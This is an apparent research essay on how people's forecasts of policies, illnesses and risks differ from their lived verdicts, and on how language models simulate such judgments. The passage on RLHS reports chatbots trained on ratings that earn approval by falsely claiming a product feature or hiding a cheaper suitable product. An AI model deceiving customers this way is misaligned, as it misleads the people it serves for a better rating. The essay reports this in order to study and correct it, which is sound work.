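No standard correction could fix all of these forecasts. Adding 20 points to every verdict based on a description would have improved the forecasts for Sweden and made the American one worse. A policy may gain support when its benefits are easier to notice than its costs. In Stockholm, drivers could see the emptier roads, while in the United States, families had dark mornings every day and could not see the oil they had saved. But this explanation is a guess from a handful of cases, and a survey in January or February also measures support for year-round summer time when its drawbacks are greatest.

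Americans now seem ready to try year-round summer time again. In AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* (2025), 56% preferred summer time all year and 42% preferred standard time. Relatively few respondents were adults in 1974, so most were judging a description of something they have never lived with in winter.

Support can also rise and then fall. In Gothenburg, 55% voted to abolish the congestion charge in a 2014 referendum, but politicians kept it. They raised it in 2015 to help pay for a package that included a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. By March 2016, support had declined. *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017) advises other cities not to take Stockholm's success for granted.

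The evidence is also biased, because people can judge a policy from experience only if it is adopted. Edinburgh held its referendum before any congestion charge began, and a clear majority rejected the proposal, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, an article by the campaign group Transport & Environment. Nobody knows what residents would have said after living with the charge for two years. Politicians may be more willing to adopt an unpopular policy when they have good reason to expect that people will grow to support it. If so, the adopted policies exaggerate how often that happens.

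### How patients and the public value illness

Health services have to compare treatments for very different conditions, so health economists put a number on how bad each condition is. In one method, called time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. Suppose someone imagines living for ten years with severe back pain and would find seven years in full health equally good. They value life with the pain at 7/10, or 0.7, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Multiplying this value by the number of years gives quality-adjusted life years, which many health services use to measure what a treatment achieves.

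Economists can put the question to members of the public, who mostly have to imagine the condition, or to patients who live with it. Suppose the public's value is 0.7 and the patients' is 0.85:

| Treatment | Gain using the public's value | Gain using the patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the pain for ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 | 10 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.5 |
| Gives ten more years of life with the pain | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 |

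If patients value life with a condition more highly than the public does, using their values halves the benefit of the cure in this example, because there is less suffering to remove. Their values also increase the benefit of keeping people with the condition alive. Patients therefore don't necessarily gain when a health service adopts their values.

According to Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, people who rate their own condition usually give it higher values than people who imagine it, but the pattern has many exceptions. Gandhi, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of health state values derived from patients and individuals*, interviewed 157 people with heart disease, 169 with cancer and 169 members of the public. Each valued ten described health states by time trade-off. On average, the heart patients' values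 were 0.11 lower than the public's. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, most differences between patients and the public were no longer statistically significant, but heart patients valued mild states 0.08 higher than the public did.

Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Quality of Life Utility-Core 10 Dimensions (QLU-C10D) scores*, also found lower values among patients than among the public. They asked 659 cancer patients in Chinese hospitals to choose between pairs of described lives that differed in health and length. From these choices they worked out how much weight patients put on each problem, such as pain or poor sleep. The group's average health was worth 0.656 by the patients' weights and 0.738 by the Chinese public's. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2006 meta-analysis that found little or no difference between patients and the public.

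Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. A patient who rates their own present health gives a lived verdict. The patients in these two studies gave described verdicts, because they judged descriptions of health, many of which didn't match their own. They did have more relevant experience than most people, but someone with mild heart disease may know what breathlessness is like and still have to imagine being unable to wash.

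The public seems to get some facts about illness wrong. In *Are preferences over health states informed?* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2017), 62 members of the public predicted how six health states would affect five parts of life, such as independence and relationships. The researchers compared these predictions with survey answers from about 8,000 people in six countries, most of whom had a diagnosed disease. The public underestimated how much anxiety and depression, relative to physical problems, reduce enjoyment of life and harm relationships. The sample was small, and the two groups answered differently worded questions, so the researchers could compare only the order of the six states. But the result suggests that a health service relying on the public's values might spend too little on mental illness.

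### Whose values should guide spending

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to fund, relies on the general public's judgments of how bad different health conditions are. The usual reason is that everyone pays for the service and should have a say. Sweden's agency for medicines and dental care prefers the judgments of people who have the condition, because they know what it is like.

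Elliott and Tsuchiya point out that patients' greater knowledge justifies using their values only if they differ from everyone else in knowledge alone. If patients also want different things, the Swedish approach gives some citizens' preferences more weight than others', which needs a stronger argument.

Elliott and Tsuchiya looked for evidence in a British survey in which 802 people chose between pairs of described lives. Someone with severe depression should know more about depression than other people do, but has no obvious reason to know more about pain. They therefore reason that if such people value freedom from pain differently, their preferences must differ. In the survey, people with serious anxiety or depression rated anxiety and depression about as bad as others did, but rated pain as worse than others did.

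That test is clever but weak here, because people with serious depression are more likely than others to have other health problems. The researchers compared people of similar age, sex, marital status and education, but acknowledge that this didn't remove differences in other health problems. Some of the depressed respondents may therefore have known more about pain after all.

Whether to use patients' values or the public's seems to depend on what they are for. If a health service wants to know how much a treatment improves patients' lives, patients are better placed to correct the public's mistakes about illness. If it is deciding how citizens should share a fixed budget, healthy people should have a say too, but they should at least know what the condition does to people. Some researchers propose combining the two sets of values. An analyst who simulates "the value of life with heart disease"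 has to say whether the simulated respondents represent patients or the general public, because for some conditions the two groups' answers will differ enough to change which treatment ranks first.

### Learning about risks by living with them

Living with an outcome does not always make people better informed about it. People who live with a rare risk usually see nothing happen, so they can learn less from experience than from being told the odds.

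*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people can choose very differently when they learn about gambles by trying them instead of reading the odds. The study gave 100 students choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 4 points or a certain 3 points. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money. The gamble is worth slightly more on average than the sure thing (0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

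The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across six such problems. Students who read the odds chose as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they really were, while students who learned from pressing the buttons chose as if those outcomes were less likely. In the example, the unlikely outcome is the 20% chance of getting nothing, which put off the students who read the odds much more than those who pressed the buttons.

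Much of the explanation is that the students stopped early, typically after 15 presses in total. Someone who tries a button seven times has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw the large prize that one of the buttons could pay.

The average gap is smaller in later research. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average difference was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and on one of the measures it almost disappeared when both options were gambles. The largest cause of the gap was that people saw only a small sample of outcomes. Some gap remained even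 when the outcomes they saw matched the true odds, so people also seem to weigh odds differently when they have seen outcomes instead of reading about them.

Hertwig and colleagues apply this to vaccination. A parent may read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children may never have seen a case. Even when both know the statistic, they can feel very differently about the risk.

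The same thing can happen with a public policy. Suppose a city builds a barrier against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. There is about a 90% chance that no such flood will come in the first ten years, in which case residents will judge the barrier after paying for it for a decade without seeing any benefit. A fall in their support would be poor evidence that the barrier was a mistake, because a decade without a flood was likely whether or not the barrier was worth building. For policies against rare disasters, a well-written description may be a better guide than experience. The laboratory gambles are much simpler, though, because residents usually have both the official odds and their own experience, and they can learn from floods in other cities.

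### Mistake, changed tastes or resignation

If residents opposed a car-free centre but approve of it after living with it, the council still has to decide what the change means. The residents may have been wrong about its effects at first, come to care about different things, or given up on what they used to want.

If the earlier verdict rested on a factual mistake, correcting the mistake beforehand should have changed it. For example, someone might have opposed the plan because they expected shops to close, but would have supported it if told that the shops would stay open. Their verdict after living with the plan is then the better one by their own standards. The Stockholm drivers who overestimated what the charge would cost them made this kind of mistake. The same applies when support falls. Americans in 1973 knew that mornings would be darker, but many probably hadn't pictured sending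 children to school in the dark.

People's tastes have changed when they believe the same facts before and after but weigh them differently. A resident may have known all along that the centre would be quieter and only later come to love the quiet. Neither verdict is then an error, and the council has to decide whose standards should count, a problem L. A. Paul raises in her work on transformative experience. The Stockholm residents who saw no effect on traffic and still came to support the charge fit this description better than the first, because they hadn't learned that the charge worked. They may have stopped associating it with a broken promise.

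Resignation is harder to detect because it can look like contentment. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Philosophers call preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Anyone who took these answers at face value would have helped the men first, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen's explanation was that the widows had learned to expect very little.

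One way to check for resignation is to make the lost option available again and see whether people still turn it down. Stockholm came close to doing this, because residents lived with the charge, then without it, and then voted when either result was possible. Resignation therefore probably doesn't explain the "yes" vote, although it might explain some of the support in later years, when no party wanted to abolish the charge any more. Time trade-off includes a similar check, because it offers an imaginary return to full health. A patient who says they are happy but would give up two of their next ten years to be well has adapted to the illness but still minds it. The check can fail for the people it matters most for, because someone who can no longer imagine being well might refuse the trade out of resignation.

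Later approval also does not by itself justify ignoring earlier opposition. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce policies that voters oppose on the grounds that voters will like them afterwards, and worries that this would justify all sorts of paternalism. Status quo bias illustrates the problem. Suppose residents are evenly split on the car-free centre, but living with any arrangement adds 10 percentage points to its support. Two years later, 60% will approve of the council's decision whether it closed the streets to cars or left them open, so a survey will seem to show that the council was right either way.

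## What language models say about lives they are asked to imagine

A council that wants to know how residents will feel two years after streets close to cars could ask a language model to answer as a resident who has lived with the change for that long. The answer might match what residents expect to feel, what they later report feeling, or neither.

No published study seems to have directly tested whether language models' answers about imagined lives are closer to what people predict they will feel or to what they later report feeling. A direct test would need data from people who did both. Researchers would give a model the information those people had when they made their predictions, then compare its answers with the predictions and the reports. Moeck and colleagues collected suitable data on everyday moods, in which forecasts of negative feelings averaged 40 out of 100 and ratings during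 the week averaged 24. A good model might give either number, depending on whether the prompt asked what people expect or what they later report, so researchers would have to try both questions.

The indirect evidence suggests that models mostly answer like outsiders who have read a description, and that they also make some mistakes people don't.

### What people write about their lives

A model's training text includes people dreading a divorce and people describing life five years after one, so the model could learn to answer like either. But what people write about an experience can differ from how they rate it. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) studied about 10,000 baseball fans who had rated their day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then been asked to explain the rating. GPT-4.1 read each fan's comments and had to predict the rating.

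The predictions ranked the fans well, with a correlation of 0.82, but were about one point too low on average. Some fans gave the day a 10 and then wrote about long queues and expensive parking. Hong and colleagues, who work for a text analysis company, conclude that fans rated the whole day but commented on whatever stood out. Part of the gap may instead come from the model avoiding the ends of the scale, since it rated the unhappiest fans' days 1.2 points too high.

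If residents of car-free cities write mostly about the delivery vans that wake them, a model trained on what they write will learn more about the vans than about the residents' ordinary days. It could then pick up something like the focusing illusion even from people who have lived in such cities.

Models may do better when they don't have to imagine a future. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (2026) compares GPT-4's ratings of emotional videos and images with the feelings of 519 people. The two matched well, even though GPT-4 is now a very old model. But these people were reacting to short clips and pictures, which is very different from living in a changed city for two years.

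### Exaggerated misfortunes

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models can predict how satisfied people are with their lives. It covers 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models received facts about each person, such as income, health, employment and country, and predicted how that person rated their life in the World Values Survey. The models, all old now, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

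A standard regression fitted to other people's answers missed by 1.37 points on average, and the models missed by 1.57 to 1.80. The gap between the regression and the worst model is therefore about 0.4 points, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues note is about the size of the effect of unemployment or marriage. It isn't surprising that the regression did better, because it learned from real answers to the same question.

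| Factor | What the models predicted, compared with real answers |
|---|---|
| Unemployment and poor health | Too large a loss of satisfaction |
| Education | Too large a benefit (three of the four models) |
| Income | Too small a difference between rich and poor |
| Feeling free to run one's own life | Too small a benefit |
| Country, after adjusting for personal circumstances | Typically between −0.5 and +0.5 points, when the real range was −2.1 to +1.0 |

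The exaggerated losses from unemployment and illness look like an outsider's forecast. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia made the same kind of mistake in Schkade and Kahneman's study. The result for income doesn't fit, though. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues found in 2006 that people overestimate how much of their time those on low incomes spend in a bad mood. A model that copied outsiders should therefore exaggerate the effect of income as well, but these models understated it. (Mood and satisfaction with life are different measures, so the comparison is only rough.)

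The models also understated differences between countries. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models rated their satisfaction as about average or lower, even though they were given each person's country. For most of the models, these errors were larger where incomes were lower and fewer people used the internet, presumably because such places produce less of the training text.

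Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were also relying on how similar the descriptions of different factors sound. To test this, they invented factors that could not have been in any real survey, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They added fabricated research papers to the prompt in which one factor raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. Then they asked about five new factors whose descriptions changed gradually from the first to the second. Three of the models predicted smoothly declining life satisfaction as the wording changed, and the trend reversed when the researchers swapped which factor was good. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but too little to rule out chance.

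This shows that models can carry an effect over from one thing to another because the descriptions are similar. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so, because someone who knew only about the unicorn and the dinosaur would have little else to go on. The risk for a council is that a model may predict misery if the description of a car-free centre reads like a ban and contentment if it reads like a new park, even though the streets would be the same.

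The study also can't show whether models predict how feelings change after an event, because it compares different people at one time and doesn't follow anyone through losing a job or falling ill. Someone who became unemployed last month counts the same as someone who has been out of work for five years. A model might correctly predict how people feel in the first months and still overestimate how much worse unemployed people feel on average.

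*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to following people through events. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 personas each. They had each model answer a personality questionnaire as each persona, told it that the persona had gone through an event such as a divorce or retirement, and had it write a first-person reflection and answer the questionnaire again. They then compared the changes in the answers with long-term studies of real people.

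In this experiment, the models usually changed personality traits too little, even when the change was in the right direction. They changed traits that human studies don't link to the event about as often as traits that those studies do link to it. Reactions also varied three to four times less among personas than among real people. So these newer models don't simply exaggerate everything. But these results concern personality, not satisfaction with life, and no time passed for the personas beyond the length of a short text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would predict that people partly recover from losing a job but recover little from a severe disability.

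*Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) estimates the effects of resilience training over a lifetime, using simulated people whose behaviour draws on 3,917 research articles. The paper warns that it probably overestimates these effects, because simulated lives have less randomness and fewer rare shocks than real ones. The effects of the car-free centre would be overestimated too if a simulated resident's parents never fell ill and their employer never moved, since the centre would then be the main thing that happened to them in two years.

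### Models and people imagining the same thing

When a model predicts people's behaviour badly, the cause may be the model itself or the difficulty of imagining the situation from a description. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* by giving people the same task as the models.

One study used records from four digital programmes, three that helped people prepare to quit smoking and one for mental well-being. In one smoking programme, for example, some users received feedback from a human. A language model had to imagine being a user who cared little about preparing to quit, felt confident about doing it and didn't much want feedback, but got it anyway. It then predicted how much effort, from 0 to 10, this user would put into the next activity, and how the user's confidence and other attitudes would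 change. Human raters predicted the same things from the same information.

The best models were generally about as accurate as the raters, but this varied by programme. In two of the programmes, no model predicted the changes in users' attitudes and circumstances as well as people did. In the programme with human feedback, several models predicted both these changes and users' effort better than people did. Models and raters were both much less accurate than estimates from real data. Between 40 and 200 real records for each type of action were enough to give more accurate estimates than every model and the raters.

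The raters and the models fell short by a similar amount, so Albers and colleagues attribute the remaining error to a gap between imagining a behaviour and doing it. If only the models had fallen short, the error would have come from the models. On their explanation, the simulation error would be small and the experience gap large, so a model that imitated the raters perfectly would still be wrong about the users.

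This reading is reasonable, but the evidence allows others. The raters were predicting strangers' behaviour, and some said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the people in the scenarios. A real user imagining next week would at least know their own habits. The raters and a model could also be equally far off in different ways. If users' real effort averages 5, for example, raters might predict 7 and a model 3.

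The five models were also old and mostly small, and Llama 3.3 70B was usually the best of them. A newer model might predict users better than the raters did. If it did so from the same descriptions, the difficulty of imagining could not be a fixed limit on what anyone can predict from those descriptions.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) shows how closely a newer model, GPT-5.4, can match people who judge lives from descriptions. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues wrote 28 basic life stories covering work, family, friends, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death, then showed pairs of stories to about 2,900 Americans and to GPT-5.4. For each pair, people answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

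Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. The model agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36).

A model needs no special insight into individuals to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with 80% of them, while two people picked at random agree only 68% of the time. People also answer inconsistently. Respondents who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for both effects, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's real preference in 86% of pairs when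 it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so either figure could easily be somewhat lower. The model can't have memorised the results, because the researchers tested it before publishing them.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at picking the life most people prefer but worse at judging how much each part of a life matters to them. The study's estimates imply that when the model answered immediately, it gave long life about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, and that when it reasoned first, it gave long life more than twice the weight people did. Only the first difference could be due to chance. A council has to make this kind of trade-off when it compares cleaner air with longer journeys. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it also strongly favoured the second story in a pair, whereas people slightly favoured the first.

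Abdel Haq and colleagues found that telling the model about individual respondents did not meaningfully improve its predictions. One version gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Another added their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to money, work, risk and long life.

These are good results for simulating how people judge lives described to them, but none of the readers had lived either life. If they overestimate how much a stressful job spoils a life because they forget that people get used to it, a model that agrees with them will overestimate it too. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model's answers reflect people's preferences or their biases. They suggest testing the model where researchers already know how biased people's answers are.

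### Mistakes that people don't make

Simulated patients show that imagining is only one of the problems. Clinics use them to train therapists and to test AI systems that interview patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The prompt specified how severe the depression was.

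The simulated patients tended to be too ill. A total score of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, but models that were told their depression was mild typically scored 12. Two models that were told only that the symptoms had a mild effect on daily life still scored above the mild range more than nine times out of ten. Models in the life satisfaction study similarly exaggerated how much poor health lowers satisfaction.

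The researchers then compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score. One real person may reach that score by sleeping badly and losing interest in things, and another by feeling worthless and being unable to concentrate. At high scores, real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, but the models did so for at most 4.5%. Nearly every simulated patient had nearly every symptom to a middling degree. The answers of two real people with the same score differed 3 to 8.6 times as much as those of two patients simulated by the same model.

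People who imagine being ill make this mistake less than models do. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms after learning that an injury would reduce their tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. The groups were small, and the students may have been injured before or known someone who had. But the difference is large enough to suggest that people can portray the unevenness of real symptoms more accurately than models.

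The variation was missing partly because the prompt contained so little about each person, as in simulated opinion surveys. Giving a model a real person's symptoms to put into words in an interview restored half to two thirds of it. Larger models, reasoning and different instructions helped but didn't remove the problem. A simulated resident described only as a strong opponent of the car-free centre will probably object to the noise, the cost, the detours and the effect on shops, while a real opponent may care only about where to park a van.

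Models' ratings of feelings can also depend heavily on how many things they rate at once. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between 20 pence and 12 pounds, on a scale from −50 to +50. In the same task, people rate gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly. But when each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of nine models rated gains clearly more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated winning 6 to 12 pounds at the top of the scale and losing the same amount only about halfway to the bottom.

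When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The preference for gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. Some change is to be expected, since people's ratings also change when they compare things side by side. But if a model's answer can drop from near the top of the scale to near the middle because the list includes other amounts, it is hard to call that answer a copy of anyone's forecast or experience.

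Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer in the first person but gave them no human persona, so a model predicting a particular resident's feelings might behave differently. An analyst can check this by asking the model to predict residents' feelings about the car-free centre alone, and then about the car-free centre together with other changes, such as a rent increase and a new tram line.

### Voting for someone's long-term interest

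Since people's forecasts are often wrong, an analyst might skip them and ask the model what would be good for residents in the long run. Political theorists make a similar distinction between delegates, who vote as their voters would, and trustees, who vote for whatever seems best for their voters. The politician Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his own judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

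Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had models play both roles for 100 imaginary American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good the results of a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. A program then added up the scores for each option:

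U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and the trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose the model gives a resident scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80 if the centre closes to cars, and 60 in every period if it doesn't. With α = 1, all periods count equally, and closing wins by 380 to 360. With α = 0.5, the early disruption counts for more, and keeping cars wins by 118 to 96. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

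On policies where experts have no clear consensus, the trustees that gave the most weight to the long term moved towards the answer the model gave when asked for its own opinion.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

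Simulated support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. Exceptions included Claude Haiku's trustees, who moved away from the model's own view on considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, and Claude Sonnet's, who moved slightly away from that model's view on the minimum wage.

On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of a trustee, to be weighed against its bias on contested issues. But on every settled issue they tested, the model's own view already matched the experts'. The trustees may therefore have voted for the model's own view on both settled and contested issues. To find out, researchers would need to test issues on which a model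 disagrees with the experts.

The change was also concentrated among certain voters. On contested policies, the share of Republicans' votes that matched the model's view rose from 19% to 62%, while the share for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Voters with incomes under $50,000 moved more than those with incomes over $100,000. Some people may misjudge their own interests more than others do, but no one can check the trustee's estimate, because an invented voter has no later life to compare it with.

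All four models are old, and newer ones may answer differently, so the direction of the shift could change. Even an unbiased trustee's vote would be a poor forecast of how residents would judge a policy after living with it, because they can be healthier and safer with the policy and still dislike it.

A council that tries this method should also ask the model, without any persona, whether to close the centre to cars. If the answer is yes, and the simulations also show closure to be in the long-term interest of nearly every simulated resident, including the shopkeeper who depends on customers with cars, the results probably reflect the model's default answer more than the residents' interests.

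## Bringing the verdict closer to the lived outcome

To narrow the experience gap, a council has to give the people judging the car-free centre, or the model imitating them, a better idea of life after the change. The cheapest way is to help them imagine it, which requires no evidence from anyone who has lived with such a change. The most expensive way is to close some streets and ask residents again later.

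### Imagining an ordinary day

In their diary exercise, Wilson and colleagues asked football fans what they would be doing on a particular day, and only then mentioned the match. A council could similarly ask residents to describe an ordinary Tuesday two years from now before telling them about the plan.

The test on 27 fans was too small to show that this makes forecasts more accurate, but Wilson and colleagues' other experiments show that it makes forecasts milder. Among 88 students, those who filled in the diary expected a match to affect their happiness less over the following three days, though not right after the game. A diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking, worked as well as one that listed pleasant and unpleasant ones. Describing a typical day instead of a specific date also works. When 62 students imagined a favourable end to a war, those who had first described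 a typical weekday expected to be 1.08 points happier than usual on a 9-point scale, compared with 2.16 points for the others.

Milder forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody could check these because the war was imaginary. The 2004 American presidential election allowed a test with 37 supporters of John Kerry, who lost. Those who made their forecasts without a diary expected their happiness to fall by 2.61 points, but two weeks after the election it was down by only 0.94. Those who first listed their usual activities in a diary expected a fall of 0.89 and reported one of 0.63. Supporters of George W. Bush hardly exaggerated even without the diary, and it made little difference to them.

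The reason the diary works is less clear. In *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2009) asked 96 students to recall a decision they regretted. Some then listed other events from that time, some solved 13 easy anagrams, and the rest did neither. Average regret was 3.69 out of 5 after the list, 3.59 after the anagrams and 4.31 with no task. In another experiment, just rating their current mood lowered people's regret. Anagrams don't remind people of other events in their lives, so Sevdalis and Harvey suggest that any mental task interferes with judging a feeling.

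These students judged past decisions, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. If it does, the diary would make every forecast milder, including the ones that were already accurate. There would also be little reason to expect the exercise to improve a language model's answers, since a model doesn't get distracted by anagrams the way a person does.

The diary should also help more with a question about residents' general happiness than with one about the car-free centre itself, because people already seem to forecast answers to the second question better.

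### Showing the consequences before asking

An analyst can simulate the consequences and show them to the judge before asking for a verdict, so that the judge doesn't have to imagine them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, called hindsight simulation, for training AI assistants. Developers often train an assistant on people's ratings of its answers. But people usually rate an answer before acting on it, so the rating depends partly on what they expect to happen. A shop's chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks.

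Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation. In simplified form, they are:

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having the feature, and U(s) is how well things would then turn out for the customer over time, with later benefits usually counting for less. In the foresight value, b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after the conversation. In the hindsight value, P(s) is the probability of s from a separate simulator, which the chatbot's statements have not influenced.

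Suppose U is +1 if the television has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. If a customer is 90% sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator assigns a 20% probability, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A more persuasive chatbot can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

The training works like this:

1. A language model plays a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't.
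2. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one of the televisions or none.
3. The simulator works out what happens next, for example that the customer finds the new television isn't 8K.
4. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares the service with that of another shop and chooses the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot to give answers more like the ones that customers preferred.

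Ordinary training leaves out the third step. To compare the two kinds of training, Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained one way or the other. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product they had bought met the requirement they had been given. After learning this, buyers also decided whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
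|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| How well the choice met the customer's needs (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The second ratings show that customers of the first chatbot had been too optimistic. Hindsight training closed the gap between first and second ratings by making the chatbot more honest, which gave customers a better basis for their first rating.

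But the participants learned the outcome without living with it. None of them took a television home, and the researchers had told them which feature to want. Their second rating is therefore still a judgment of a description, though a better description. The study shows that people change their minds when they learn a relevant fact, but it can't show whether they would have got used to a worse picture after a month.

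For the car-free centre, the council could have a model describe a resident's week two years after the change, including journey times, noise and shop closures, and then ask real or simulated residents for their verdict. The model should base its description on traffic forecasts and evidence from other cities. If it relied on the council's own brochure, the description would repeat the brochure's optimism, and residents would in effect be judging the brochure.

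A wrong simulated outcome can also mislead the judge. Liang and colleagues tested how well chatbots served customers in simulated shopping. A chatbot trained with hindsight from a weaker simulator scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the stronger simulator and −0.71 for ordinary training. Training can tolerate a simulator's errors because they are unrelated to what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. A council making a single decision lacks this protection. If the account describes trams coming every five minutes but they come every twenty, all the residents who read it will be too optimistic, and surveying more of them won't correct the error.

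Judges also need to see what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. In this version of the training, customers never learned about the products they hadn't bought, so the training didn't discourage the chatbot from hiding them. Residents should likewise read about the same week with the streets still open to cars, or they may credit the plan with improvements that would have come anyway.

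### Asking people who have been there

In a grant abstract on Grantome, psychologists write that earlier attempts to improve people's imagination either failed completely or worked only in limited circumstances. They recommend surrogation, which means asking someone who has already had the experience instead of trying to imagine it.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues published two tests of this in 2009. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the first, in which 33 women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some women saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then received the other information too, so that all the women knew the same things when they met the man. According to Time's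 *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), forecasts based on the other woman's rating had errors 49% smaller than forecasts based on the profile.

In the second test, 88 students each wrote a story that another student would supposedly use to judge their personality. All received the same unflattering verdict. Some had predicted their reaction after reading descriptions of the possible verdicts, and others after seeing only how one earlier student had felt about the unflattering one. The second group's prediction errors were 63% smaller.

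The participants didn't believe this worked. Even after their dates, 84% of the women thought a profile would help them more than another woman's rating next time. Residents may therefore give little weight to reports from another city if the council simply adds them to its description of the plan. The experiments don't show how people combine a description with someone else's report, because no participant had both when making a forecast.

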